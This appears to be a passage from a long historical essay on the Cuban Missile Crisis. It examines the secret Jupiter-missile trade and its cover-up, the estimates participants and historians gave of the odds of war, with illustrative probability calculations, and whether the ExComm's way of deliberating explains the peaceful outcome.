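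Kennedy's advisers objected to a trade mainly because it would damage NATO. Bundy said the allies would think Washington was trying "to sell our allies for our interests". He called this view irrational and crazy but "a terribly powerful fact", and told Kennedy that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance shared his assessment. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, reported that the American ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, considered a trade "absolutely anathema" to the Turks. Nitze also feared that it would raise the question of removing nuclear weapons from NATO altogether.

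Other objections concerned the terms themselves. Dillon feared that a trade would call into question all the American bases around the Soviet Union, and pointed to a sentence in which Khrushchev complained that they surrounded his country. Thompson thought the Soviets might exchange missile for missile, plane for plane and technician for technician, which would leave Soviet forces in Cuba. Kennedy replied that American planes and technicians would also remain in Turkey. Rusk wanted to keep Cuba separate, as a Western Hemisphere problem, and leave the Jupiters to disarmament talks between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

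In Bundy and Blight's account, Kennedy and his advisers disagreed because he was thinking of world opinion and they were thinking of the NATO governments. Each side probably judged its own audience correctly. But most of the advisers were also comparing the trade with getting the missiles out of Cuba in exchange for only a promise, while Kennedy was comparing it with a war. If he was right that Khrushchev could not retreat from a public demand, his comparison was the relevant one.

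The advisers also made the embassies' reports sound more alike than they were. Bundy told Kennedy that Hare's "long telegram" and the others all made the same point. If he meant the telegram that Burr and Nuti describe in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he left out half of it. Hare warned that the Turks must not think Washington had traded away their interests to appease an enemy. But he also thought that a "good case could be made" for exchanging the missiles if the government found the right way to do it, perhaps by replacing them with submarine-launched Polaris missiles or by getting Italy to give up its Jupiters first. The ambassador in Rome had written that the Italian reaction "would probably be manageable".

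Nobody had prepared the Turks. Kennedy asked repeatedly whether anyone had spoken to them, and said he had been talking about it for a week. Ball answered that the Turks would have taken the matter to NATO and Moscow would have learned of it immediately. Not telling them was a reasonable precaution, but it left Kennedy with no ally ready to agree when the offer arrived.

Before accepting the trade, Kennedy wanted work on the Cuban sites to stop, and he wanted Turkey and NATO to see for themselves that a trade was wise. He said he would rather impose a total blockade than accept it over their opposition.

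### The argument while Kennedy was out of the room

Late in the afternoon, after news that a missile had shot down an American U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy left the meeting and McNamara took charge. McNamara said that if the United States launched a large attack on Cuba and invaded, the Soviets would probably attack the Jupiters in Turkey. NATO would then have to strike back, at the very least against Soviet ships or naval bases in the Black Sea, which he called "damned dangerous". He therefore wanted to disarm the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba and put Polaris submarines off the Turkish coast instead.

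Lyndon Johnson objected to this plan, asking why the United States shouldn't trade the missiles if McNamara was willing to give them up anyway. Ball also objected that the United States would be giving up its missiles for nothing and might still suffer a reprisal in Berlin. He now wanted to accept Khrushchev's offer and replace the Jupiters with Polaris. When Bundy asked what would be left of NATO, Ball replied that "if NATO isn't any better than that, it isn't that good to us."

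McCone also moved towards a trade. He wanted to send Khrushchev a threatening letter about the attacks on American planes and, in the same message, "trade these Turkish things out right now". He reminded the others that everybody had favoured a trade during the previous week, and Ball recalled that they had thought it an easy and advantageous deal. Some of the opposition that morning may therefore have been to accepting a trade under public pressure, rather than to giving up the missiles in Turkey.

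Kennedy may not have heard how far opinion had shifted. When he returned, Ball, McCone and McNamara were apparently elsewhere, drafting letters. Bundy told him there was a substantial difference of opinion and asked Thompson to explain it. Thompson argued against any sign that Washington would accept a trade.

### The "Trollope ploy"

By then Kennedy had approved a reply that treated Khrushchev's first letter as a firm offer to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and accepted that offer. Historians call this the Trollope ploy, after the Victorian novelist Anthony Trollope, whose young heroines tend to take an ambiguous gesture as a marriage proposal.

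Robert Kennedy claimed in his memoir that he had suggested answering Khrushchev's first letter. But on the tape, Bundy proposes early in the day that the president say he prefers to deal with the "interesting proposals of last night", and Edwin Martin later suggests answering the first letter without mentioning Turkey. Sorensen also argued for answering it privately while they waited on the public one. Robert Kennedy did push hard for a direct acceptance when the others were stuck on a defensive draft by Stevenson. According to an article for History News Network, Rusk thought that Thompson had originally suggested the idea and that Robert Kennedy had brought it up at the table. Sorensen left the claim unchallenged when he completed the memoir for publication, according to the site's other copy of the article.

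Thompson's argument seems to have been decisive. Kennedy said that Khrushchev could not take the missiles out of Cuba after publicly asking for the Jupiters. Thompson disagreed. He thought the important thing for Khrushchev was to be able to say, "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion," and that the second letter might be only an attempt to get more. Kennedy agreed to try this approach, but he still expected Khrushchev to repeat the demand, and he insisted that the American reply require work on the missile sites to stop.

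Kennedy answered the second letter's demand to remove the Jupiters by word of mouth, on the same evening as his public reply. The name "Trollope ploy" suggests instead that he ignored that letter and that Khrushchev fell for the trick, and the public letters alone can be read that way.

### The private assurance

According to Bundy's later account in the National Security Archive's collection, Rusk proposed at that evening's unrecorded Oval Office meeting that an oral message accompany the letter. Robert Kennedy would tell Dobrynin that there could be no deal over the missiles in Turkey, but that the president was determined to remove them and would do so once the crisis was over. If the Soviets ever referred to this assurance, it would be void.

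The group quickly agreed, and decided to tell nobody outside the room. Bundy explained that they were worried about the damage a public bargain would do if it appeared to sacrifice Turkey's interests. They also knew from the day's discussion that even some of their closest colleagues might see a private assurance as a betrayal, so they kept it from people who had taken part in that discussion. McCone, one of those excluded, had just recommended trading the Jupiters outright, and Johnson had argued for the same trade.

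According to Welch and Blight, Taylor and Nitze never learned from their colleagues that Robert Kennedy had met Dobrynin that evening. Taylor was therefore advising on when to attack Cuba without knowing the terms Kennedy had offered to avoid an attack.

When Robert Kennedy returned from his meeting with Dobrynin, the full committee was back in session, discussing what to tell NATO. He advised against mentioning a trade. If the Soviets found that Washington was willing to make a deal on Turkey, he said, they would push for that and then for Italy too. He had just told Dobrynin privately that Turkey would not be an obstacle. The president knew this, but then described the instructions for Hare as an effort to avoid "this trade". The evening tape is therefore a poor guide to what either brother thought, because both were hiding the assurance to Dobrynin from others at the table.

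### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy and Ambassador Dobrynin met alone at the Justice Department at about 7:45 p.m. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) and Robert Kennedy's memoir describe the offer differently.

| Question | Robert Kennedy's memoir | Dobrynin's cable |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the subject of Turkey? | Dobrynin | Dobrynin |
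| Was it part of a deal? | No "quid pro quo" under threat or pressure | No insurmountable difficulty if Turkey was the only obstacle to a settlement |
| Which missiles would go? | Those in Turkey and Italy | Those in Turkey |
| When? | A short time after the crisis | Four to five months would be needed |
| What if the Soviets kept their bases in Cuba? | "We would remove them" | Washington would get rid of them, in the extreme case by bombing |
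| When was an answer due? | The next day, as "a statement of fact" and not an ultimatum | The next day if possible, as "a request, and not an ultimatum" |

The cable is better evidence than the memoir on the missiles in Turkey. Dobrynin wrote it within hours for a government that needed to know exactly what the Americans had offered, while Sorensen removed the deal from the memoir because it was still secret even on the American side. But the cable is not a transcript, and an ambassador may tidy up a conversation when he reports it.

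This was in substance a deal. Robert Kennedy tied the Jupiter missiles to the rest of the settlement, gave a period for removing them, and said the president was ready to agree with Khrushchev about them. Rusk later insisted the message was only information, and recalled telephoning Robert Kennedy during the meeting to make sure he presented it that way. But the Americans were asking Khrushchev to remove his missiles, and whether theirs would go too obviously mattered to him. Calling the promise "information" let the Americans deny a bargain afterwards without changing what Khrushchev would get.

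It also came with a soft deadline. In both accounts Robert Kennedy asked for an answer by Sunday and warned of military action, but in neither did he say that an attack would begin on Monday without one. He told Dobrynin that shooting back at Cuban gunners could start a chain reaction, and that bombing the bases would lead the Soviets to retaliate in Europe, where a real war would begin. These warnings put pressure on Khrushchev but also showed him that the president feared the same outcome.

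In his memoirs, Khrushchev recalled Dobrynin reporting that the American military might overthrow the president and seize power. Dobrynin's cable contains only Robert Kennedy's remark, as if in passing, about unreasonable people among the generals and elsewhere who were "itching for a fight". Rusk thought that Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it. The cable does support Khrushchev on Robert Kennedy's state of mind. Dobrynin had never seen Kennedy so upset, and noted that Kennedy kept returning to the lack of time instead of picking arguments as usual.

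Two of Robert Kennedy's statements were inaccurate. He told Dobrynin that only two or three people in Washington besides himself and his brother knew about the offer, but the number was probably seven. In his memoir he claims to have said that the president had ordered the Jupiters out "some time ago", but Welch and Blight found no sign of such an order in the transcript. Rusk remembered raising the matter with the Turkish foreign minister in May 1961. The minister asked for a delay until Polaris submarines became available in 1963, and the president agreed. The Jupiters may have been leaving eventually, but the president had only a vague intention to remove them until Khrushchev's demand led him to commit to it.

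### The plan held in reserve

Kennedy may also have prepared to make the trade in public. Rusk disclosed this in a letter read to participants at a conference in Hawk's Cay, Florida, in March 1987. The Los Angeles Times article *JFK Was Ready to Trade, Didn't Have To* helped bring the disclosure to a wider audience that year.

According to Rusk, Kennedy told him to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement in which U Thant would propose that the Americans remove the Jupiters from Turkey and the Soviets remove their missiles from Cuba. Cordier was to give U Thant the statement only after a further signal from Washington. Khrushchev accepted the other terms, so Rusk never sent the signal.

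The plan would have made the trade easier to accept, since Kennedy could have said yes to the United Nations instead of to Khrushchev. He might still have faced an angry Turkish government, but he would not have had to defend the idea as his own.

The story rests on Rusk's testimony. He believed that only he, Kennedy and Cordier had known about it, and the other two were dead by 1987. The statement has never appeared. Rusk and Bundy also remembered differently who was in the Oval Office that evening. Rusk (1985) said in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas Schoenbaum ca. 1985* that sixteen members of the ExComm would write sixteen rather different accounts of the crisis, and the same caution applies to his own account.

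Even so, the plan fits what Kennedy said on tape. He repeatedly called the trade reasonable, and he wanted any such proposal to come from the Turks and NATO rather than from the United States alone. Rusk also had little to gain by inventing the plan, because it made Kennedy look more willing to compromise than the official story did.

Bundy and Blight go too far when they conclude from that day's transcript that Kennedy "would not go to war". Rusk described an option that Kennedy had prepared, not a decision to use it, and Kennedy was also preparing for an attack that same evening. The evidence probably supports no more than Welch and Blight's more careful claim that he seems to have been prepared to trade if the alternative was military action.

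### Keeping it secret

In his public acceptance on 28 October, which a later State Department document quotes, Khrushchev relied on Kennedy's statement that there would be "no attack, no invasion of Cuba" by the United States or other countries of the hemisphere. He did not mention Turkey. That same day he also sent a private letter to get the arrangement over the Jupiter missiles confirmed in writing. Dobrynin brought it to Robert Kennedy on the 29th, and Robert Kennedy sharply rejected the letter the next day.

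Khrushchev now had to trust an oral promise that the other side would deny. At the end of his cable of 30 October, published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin asked for instructions and suggested telling the Americans that Moscow was willing to continue the confidential exchange. He did not recommend pressing them further. Keeping the promise secret made sense for the Soviets, since publishing it would have given Kennedy a reason to withdraw it.

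Kennedy started denying the deal immediately. The National Security Archive has published recordings of telephone calls in which he told three former presidents, Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover, that there had been no deal. McNamara and Rusk later told Congress the same, but Senator John Stennis was convinced there had been a trade. Some State Department officials had also heard that Kennedy had approved one. On 30 October one of them, Seymour Weiss, asked a colleague to find out what had happened, because he was sure the president's advisers had rejected the idea.

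The harshest part of the cover-up was the attack on Stevenson. In early December, Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett quoted an "unadmiring official" in the *Saturday Evening Post* as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich" and had wanted to exchange American bases for Cuban ones. Kennedy's aides called the charge false and malicious. Stevenson had in fact recommended a trade, but so had others, and Kennedy had secretly made one.

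The official was probably Kennedy himself. In March 1964 the magazine's editor, Clay Blair, wrote to ask Alsop whether he still had the manuscript with the president's edits. Alsop replied that the president's part had to remain secret. He said he had sent the manuscript to Kennedy as a Christmas present and that it had since been "reduced to ashes". Alsop's son later told the historian Gregg Herken that Kennedy had added the line by hand. No page with his handwriting survives, but the letters are hard to explain if he had nothing to do with it. The attack helped hide the deal, since few readers would suspect a president of doing what his officials accused Stevenson of wanting.

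### Taking down the Jupiters

Kennedy still had to persuade Turkey and Italy to give up their Jupiter missiles without telling them why. The promise covered only Turkey, but Washington could hardly call the missiles there obsolete and leave the same ones in Italy, so it decided to remove all 45. It told both governments that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace the Jupiters, and that the submarines were more modern and much harder to destroy. This explanation was true, but it also helped conceal the promise.

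McNamara raised the removal of the missiles with the Italian and Turkish defence ministers in Paris in December 1962. The Turkish minister, İlhami Sancar, said that it would hurt confidence in the United States and leave his country feeling alone. His government later asked to put Turkish crews on the submarines, but Washington refused. Italy agreed more quickly, but its leaders suspected a deal with Moscow. When Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani asked Kennedy and McNamara about one in January, both denied it. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that month and reported that "almost everyone" he spoke to believed there had been one. Some of them had noticed that Washington wanted to start the removals by 1 April, which looked like a deadline.

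The Turkish military was harder to persuade. McNamara sent General Robert Wood, who ran the Pentagon's military assistance programmes, to negotiate with the Turkish General Staff from 10 to 13 March (National Security Archive, 2023). The White House dropped planned cuts in military aid to Turkey and promised an increase. It also offered earlier delivery of F-104 aircraft and sent the Polaris submarine *Sam Houston* to Izmir on 14 April. These concessions were tiny compared with a war, but the United States still had to make them to remove missiles it considered useless.

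McNamara put his general counsel, John McNaughton, in charge of removing the Jupiters and told him not to ask why. The Air Force, which did not know about the deal either, called the operation Pot Pie. Work began in Italy in early April and in Turkey on 15 April, and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on the 24th. Robert Kennedy had spoken of four or five months, but almost six had passed by then, so the promise to Khrushchev was kept slightly late. The State Department told its embassies not to help the press photograph the work, but not to block pictures of trucks leaving the bases, because too much secrecy might attract attention.

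### How the secret came out

In 1969 the memoir strongly hinted at a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union. The next year, the former Turkish prime minister İsmet İnönü told his parliament that Turkey had learned of such a deal in 1963. The political scientist Graham Allison concluded in 1971 that there had plainly been a deal. Later in the decade, the historian Barton Bernstein used newly released documents to argue that Robert Kennedy had given Dobrynin a "hedged promise".

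The former officials held to their story for much longer. *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times report of Rusk's disclosure, still described the offer to Dobrynin as a commitment to remove the Jupiters only on their existing schedule. Rusk had revealed the unused plan while the official account still treated the Jupiters' removal as a coincidence. The full acknowledgement came at a conference in Moscow in January 1989, when Dobrynin challenged the memoir and Sorensen confirmed that the Jupiters had been part of the deal. Dobrynin's cable, released later, confirmed the main terms.

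Parts of the American government continued to censor references to the missiles in Turkey even after the information was public. The National Security Archive's *Defense Department Deletes Khrushchev's Public Statements about Jupiter Missiles in Turkey* (2014) reproduces a document that the Pentagon released in September 2013. Pentagon reviewers had deleted the word "Turkey" from an offer that Khrushchev had made publicly.

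### Was the secrecy worth it?

Secrecy made a quick settlement much easier on 27 October. Turkey had publicly rejected the missile trade that day, and several of Kennedy's advisers expected an open deal to split NATO. Kennedy also thought he had very little time to consult the allies first. A private promise gave Khrushchev something he had asked for without requiring Turkey to agree overnight. It also let Kennedy spend months negotiating the missiles' removal with Turkey, with better aircraft and more military aid to offer, instead of announcing it as a concession.

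The promise to remove the Jupiter missiles may not have decided Khrushchev's retreat. He could defend the retreat by citing the pledge not to invade Cuba, as Thompson had predicted, and he also feared losing control of events. But he wanted the missile promise enough to ask for it in writing the next day. Offering it was still sensible, because the Jupiters were worth very little to Kennedy and he could not know whether Khrushchev would settle for less.

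Most of these benefits had run out by the end of April 1963, when the missiles were gone. Disclosure would still have embarrassed the Kennedys and annoyed the Turks, but it could no longer have stopped the removal. The officials kept the secret for another quarter of a century, leaving the public with a misleading account in which Kennedy refused to bargain over Turkey, threatened force, and made Khrushchev back down. Firmness did play a part, since Khrushchev faced a blockade and the prospect of an invasion. But the people who admired that firmness did not know that Kennedy had also offered a concession, and had possibly prepared to make a larger one in public.

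Peter Kornbluh, who directs the National Security Archive's Cuba project, argues that the cover-up kept a generation of scholars, policymakers and even presidents from fully understanding how the two leaders avoided nuclear war. The most striking case is Johnson, who became president thirteen months later. He had asked on 27 October why the United States should not simply trade the missiles, but Kennedy's inner group did not tell him about the trade. It would be hard to show that not knowing changed any particular decision he made.

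## How likely was war, in Kennedy's estimate and in others'?

Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to Theodore Sorensen's 1965 biography *Kennedy* (p. 705, as cited in Hellman's 2022 *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The figure is Sorensen's report of a remark, not a line from the ExComm tapes. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on applying engineers' methods to nuclear war, says Kennedy made the estimate after the crisis. He died in November 1963, so he can't have made it much more than a year later. He knew better than anyone what he had been prepared to do, but by then he also knew that Khrushchev had given way.

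### What the figure covers

Kennedy's estimate gives the odds of war but doesn't specify nuclear war. War could have meant fighting between American and Soviet troops in Cuba, a battle over Berlin or a full nuclear exchange. Kennedy feared that each would lead to the next, so he may not have distinguished between them.

It is also unclear which day the figure applies to. In *We haven't got but one more day*, a game-theory study of the crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) report that Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20 per cent on the day the blockade took effect, a figure they take from the journalist Michael Dobbs. They cite the higher figure, which they call a "later estimate", as evidence that the danger was growing. It probably was, but if Kennedy gave the higher figure after the crisis, looking back on all of it, the two numbers don't show that he thought the danger was growing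 at the time.

The odds also depended on what Kennedy would do. At a JFK Library (2002) forum, McNamara said that if the advisers had recommended an immediate attack on the first day and Kennedy had ordered it, nuclear war would have followed "without any question". He was too certain, since the Soviet commander in Cuba had no permission to use his nuclear weapons. But he clearly thought an air strike was much more likely than a blockade to lead to nuclear war.

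One member of Kennedy's group told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that after the U-2 was lost he expected a military resolution unless they quickly found a peaceful one. By that evening Kennedy had secretly offered to remove the Jupiters, and he may have had a public trade in reserve. When Kennedy gave odds, he was partly predicting his own decisions, so an adviser who didn't know about the offer or the possible trade had good reason to think war more likely than Kennedy did.

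### How the figure changed in retelling

Later writers have changed what the estimate referred to, when it was made and even who made it. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) gave it as Kennedy's odds of nuclear war "at one stage". Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* places it during the standoff. Harvard Gazette's *JFK and the Cuban missile crisis* (2007) attributes the same range to historians writing in hindsight, not to Kennedy, and adds an estimate of 100 million deaths.

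The Harvard article reports on a forum with Sorensen and the political scientist Graham Allison, who had quoted the figure on the first page of his 1971 book. The reporter may have lost track of where the figure came from, but a reader of the article would think several scholars had studied the evidence and arrived at these odds.

The change from "war" to "nuclear war" matters most. People usually quote the figure to show how well Kennedy did, but if he believed his policy carried up to an even chance of nuclear war, he took an appalling risk over missiles that he thought added only modestly to a danger Americans already faced. Reading the figure as the odds of some kind of war is more charitable and, I think, more plausible.

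Some evidence that has emerged since the crisis makes war look less likely, although Foreign Affairs also claims that none does. Citing the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Dixit and colleagues report that the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, resolved on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy knew none of this, so he had reason to think a deliberate Soviet decision to fight was more likely than it was. However, the undetected tactical weapons and the nuclear torpedoes made an unplanned nuclear war more likely.

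### What the other participants thought

In 1987 Kennedy's surviving advisers met a group of scholars at Harvard. Nye, who was there, recalls in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50* (2012) McNamara saying that during the crisis he had thought the chance of nuclear war might be one in 50. McNamara rated it much higher after he learned in the 1990s that Soviet nuclear weapons had already reached Cuba. Dillon said the risk had been about zero, and Taylor also thought it low. Hellman quotes Bundy's estimate of "one in 100" from a 1997 article by Thomas Blanton.

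McNamara also wrote in 1986 that he had "feared I might never live to see another Saturday night". This fear is consistent with odds of one in 50, because a 2 per cent chance of dying within the week would frighten most people. Sorensen went further, recalling in The Daily Princetonian's *JFK speechwriter recalls Cuba crisis* (2006) that "we thought Saturday would be the last day on earth." He can hardly have meant this literally, since the group spent that Saturday planning for Monday. Such memories show how the day felt but are poor evidence of how likely war was.

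Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down. The National Security Archive says that McNamara and Bundy began to speak publicly about the crisis in the early 1980s because Ronald Reagan's apparent taste for brinkmanship alarmed them. Bundy probably believed his low figure, since he gave it despite having this reason to stress the danger. In the Los Angeles Times profile *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he also takes the optimistic view that the chances of nuclear war have shrunk with every decade since 1945. Dillon and Taylor had wanted a tougher policy, which a low estimate made easier to defend. Neither knew about the promise to remove the Jupiters, so it can't have been the reason for their confidence.

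Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, belonged to one of the working groups. He and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in 1,000 and one in 100 because they thought American nuclear superiority left Khrushchev no choice but to back down. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012). But this argument covers only a war that Khrushchev chose, and Ellsberg later decided that he had missed how far both leaders were losing control.

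By 2017 Daniel Ellsberg had changed his mind completely. In his book *The Doomsday Machine*, he puts the risk on 27 October above Paul Nitze's estimate of one in ten. Milan's *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* reproduces the passage.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 20% | War | 24 October 1962 |
| Kennedy | One in three to even | War | After the crisis |
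| McNamara | 1 in 50 | Nuclear war | 1987, recalling his view in 1962 |
| Bundy | 1 in 100 | Nuclear exchange | In print by 1997 |
| Dillon | About zero | Nuclear war | 1987, recalling his view in 1962 |
| Ellsberg and his superiors | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | War | During the crisis |
| Ellsberg | Above 1 in 10 on 27 October | All-out war | 2017 |
| Hellman | Above 1 in 10 | Full-scale nuclear war | 2022 |

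### From war to nuclear war

Kennedy and Bundy were estimating different things, so both could have been right even though their estimates differ by a factor of at least 33. An invented example shows how.

Suppose there was a 40 per cent chance that the United States would attack Cuba. If it did, there was a 50 per cent chance that Soviet forces would use a nuclear weapon, and if they did that, a 50 per cent chance of general nuclear war. The chance of reaching general nuclear war by this path is the product of the three:

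0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

Now take an adviser who agrees about the 40 per cent but does not know that the Soviets have tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. He might put the second step at only 5 per cent. His answer is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5, which is 1 per cent, the same as Bundy's figure. (None of these inputs is an estimate for 1962.)

The total risk would be higher than the risk along this path, because war could also have come through Berlin or an accident at sea. If those other paths together had an independent 3 per cent chance of ending in general nuclear war, the total in the first version would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.97), or about 13 per cent.

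Dean Acheson seems to have taken the advisers through a similar sequence without any numbers. As Sorensen told it at the JFK Library forum, Acheson recommended bombing the missile sites and expected the Soviets to bomb NATO missiles in Turkey in return. NATO would then have to bomb sites inside the Soviet Union. When someone asked what would happen after that, Acheson said he hoped cooler heads would prevail. Sorensen was telling the story for laughs forty years later, so the wording is doubtful. But anyone who recommended a strike needed some reason to think the escalation would stop, and hoping that it would was a weak reason.

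Hellman suggests that, if the reports about the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 are correct, a chance of around 25 per cent that the crew would use the nuclear torpedo is not unreasonable, since one of two officers wanted to use it. Two officers are a very small sample, and the accounts of what the captain ordered conflict. Hellman also says that the submarine incidents alone justify his estimate of more than 10 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. With a 25 per cent chance of firing, that would require at least a 40 per cent chance that one torpedo led to full-scale war. This is possible, but Kennedy and Khrushchev both had strong reasons to stop, and Kennedy had just put off retaliating for a pilot's death.

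Dixit and colleagues instead calculate the risk day by day, in a model with thirteen steps, one for each day of the crisis. Each day, both leaders choose whether to concede or hold out. If both hold out, disaster strikes with a probability *p* that rises every day. Neither leader knows how much the other fears war. Leaders who fear it greatly concede early, so those still holding out late in the crisis are the stubborn ones. If each leader has a probability *q* of conceding on a given day, the chance of disaster that day is (1 − *q*)² × *p*, provided the crisis has lasted that long.

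They call the resulting risks "frighteningly high". But they chose inputs consistent with the participants' estimates, so their result cannot independently confirm those estimates. They also assume that disaster is certain on the last day if neither side concedes, and that leaders can reduce the daily risk only by conceding. Kennedy had other ways to reduce it, such as keeping his ships away from a tanker. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why two men who dreaded war let the crisis continue, since each could hope that the other would concede the next day.

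### What survival shows about the odds

*What Are the Odds* (2018), a scholarly viewpoint article, examines whether the world survived the Cold War because deterrence made war very unlikely or mainly through luck. The peaceful end of the missile crisis does little to settle this question.

As another illustration, suppose someone is undecided between two views. On one, the crisis had a 50 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. On the other, it had a 1 per cent chance. The person gives each view equal weight and then learns that there was no war. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the new weight on the 50 per cent view is:

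(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.25 / 0.745, or about 34 per cent.

Belief in the alarming view falls only from 50 to 34 per cent, because on that view peace was as likely as war. Averaging over both views, this person should still expect about a 17 per cent chance of nuclear war in another crisis of the same kind. It would take seven such crises, all ending peacefully, to push belief in the alarming view below 1 per cent.

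Hellman argues that near misses are more informative than survival. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which tails means peace. Every toss has landed on tails, but he says the 1962 coin teetered on its edge first. He draws an analogy with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000 and so looked extremely safe. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these partial failures could have seen the danger before a burst tyre led to the fatal crash.

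This is a good reason to study the accidents of October 1962, but the comparison with Concorde is limited. Concorde's engineers could count tyre failures over many flights and work out how often one led to a puncture. There was only one missile crisis, and its near misses can be read in two ways. Arkhipov calmed his captain aboard B-59, which may show that the submarine came close to firing, or that having a second senior officer aboard was an effective safeguard.

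### What the odds of a single crisis can mean

The missile crisis happened once and did not end in war, so its outcome cannot show whether "one in three" was correct. One way to interpret the number is to imagine many similar crises, as Hellman does when he says that humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten crises as severe as 1962. If each carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of surviving all ten would be 35 per cent. At a risk of one in three it would be under 2 per cent, and at Bundy's one in 100 it would be about 90 per cent. But it is hard to decide which crises count as similar, since a crisis with a different president or without Soviet submarines might have had very different odds.

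The number can also express how strongly a person believes something, given what he knows. Kennedy's odds would then mean that he was at least half as confident of war as of peace, and at most equally confident of both. Such a belief can be more or less reasonable even though nobody can check it against an observed frequency. It should change with new evidence, as McNamara's did in the 1990s, and it should fit the person's other beliefs. For example, Dillon's near-zero estimate is hard to reconcile with Taylor's view on 18 October that fighting over Berlin would lead to general war, unless Dillon thought the Soviets would never move against Berlin.

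In either sense, the number needs a period of time, since "the probability of a nuclear war" makes no sense without one, as Hellman says. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the example of a 0.1 per cent risk each year, which adds up to roughly 10 per cent over a century. Kennedy's estimate presumably covered the rest of the crisis, from whichever day he had in mind.

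### Did such a number guide any decision?

Kennedy talked about risk by comparing options, and the records of the meetings don't show him choosing a policy because of a numerical estimate of the odds of war. On 16 October he said that if the United States did nothing after warning the Soviets, "then I think our risks increase", and two days later he asked which action would lessen the chances of a nuclear exchange. Bernstein finds that nobody on the ExComm dwelt on the likelihood of a catastrophic error, and that the members usually assumed they could manage the crisis well.

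The estimates that did influence Kennedy were of how many missiles an air strike would destroy. At a JFK Library (2007) event, Sorensen remembered the figure as about four-fifths. Kennedy could act on those estimates without knowing the overall chance of war.

Policymakers can often choose between options by comparing their risks, without knowing the size of either. If a strike is more likely than a blockade to cause a nuclear war, the blockade is safer whether the two risks are 10 and 3 per cent or 1 and 0.3 per cent. The size of the risk matters more when reducing it requires giving something up. If a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people, then removing even Bundy's one in 100 chance would have saved a million lives on average, which is worth far more than the Jupiters were. Kennedy and Bundy could therefore have agreed on the trade while disagreeing about the odds. The disagreement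 with Dillon did affect policy. Nye reports that because Dillon could not see how the crisis could have led to nuclear war, he had been willing to push the Soviets harder and take more risks than McNamara.

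## Did the committee's way of deliberating cause the good outcome?

Rusk, McNamara, Robert Kennedy, Dillon and Bundy all took part in the decision to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, which ended in disaster. Eighteen months later the same five men sat on the ExComm, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba without a war. The social psychologist Irving Janis thought the second group had deliberated better than the first. Other writers attribute the outcome to a convenient silence in the group's discussions, to Kennedy's own judgement, or to luck.

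### Janis and the lesson of the Bay of Pigs

In *Groupthink*, Janis describes close-knit groups whose members want agreement so much that they stop judging alternatives realistically. He lists eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted, and see the enemy as too evil, weak or stupid to negotiate with. They press doubters to conform, keep quiet about their own doubts, mistake silence for agreement, and shield the leader from unwelcome facts.

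He found many examples of this before the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, sent the president and Rusk a memorandum against the plan but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a birthday party and told him to stop pushing, because the president had made up his mind. The president asked sceptical questions, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately. When he polled the group at the most important meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger. Rusk failed to pass on the objections of three outsiders, one of them his own intelligence chief.

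Janis thought the ExComm had escaped all this. As Steyer and Laroche (2013), in *Book review*, summarise his verdict, its members stayed open to dissent, went through the options systematically, and set aside rank and protocol. (They were reviewing David Gibson's book on the tapes.)

The tapes support the claim about dissent. Kennedy leaned towards an air strike on the first day, and a group eager to please him would have spent the week planning one. Instead, several advisers argued for other courses, and some changed their minds more than once. The claim about a systematic review has weaker support. Janis relied on memoirs and interviews, and the evidence for the most orderly procedure they describe, in which two drafting groups exchanged papers, comes partly from Robert Kennedy's memoir.

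The contrast with the Bay of Pigs is also weaker evidence for the committee's method than it seems. In 1961 the CIA brought the group a plan that needed only approval, and its representatives were there to defend it, whereas nobody brought such a plan to the first meeting on the missiles. The advisers also had more to fear in 1962, and the danger of nuclear war could have made them careful under almost any procedure.

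*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, explains that Janis developed the theory by contrasting four fiascos with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis. Because he used the crisis to develop the theory, the crisis can't also serve as an independent test of it.

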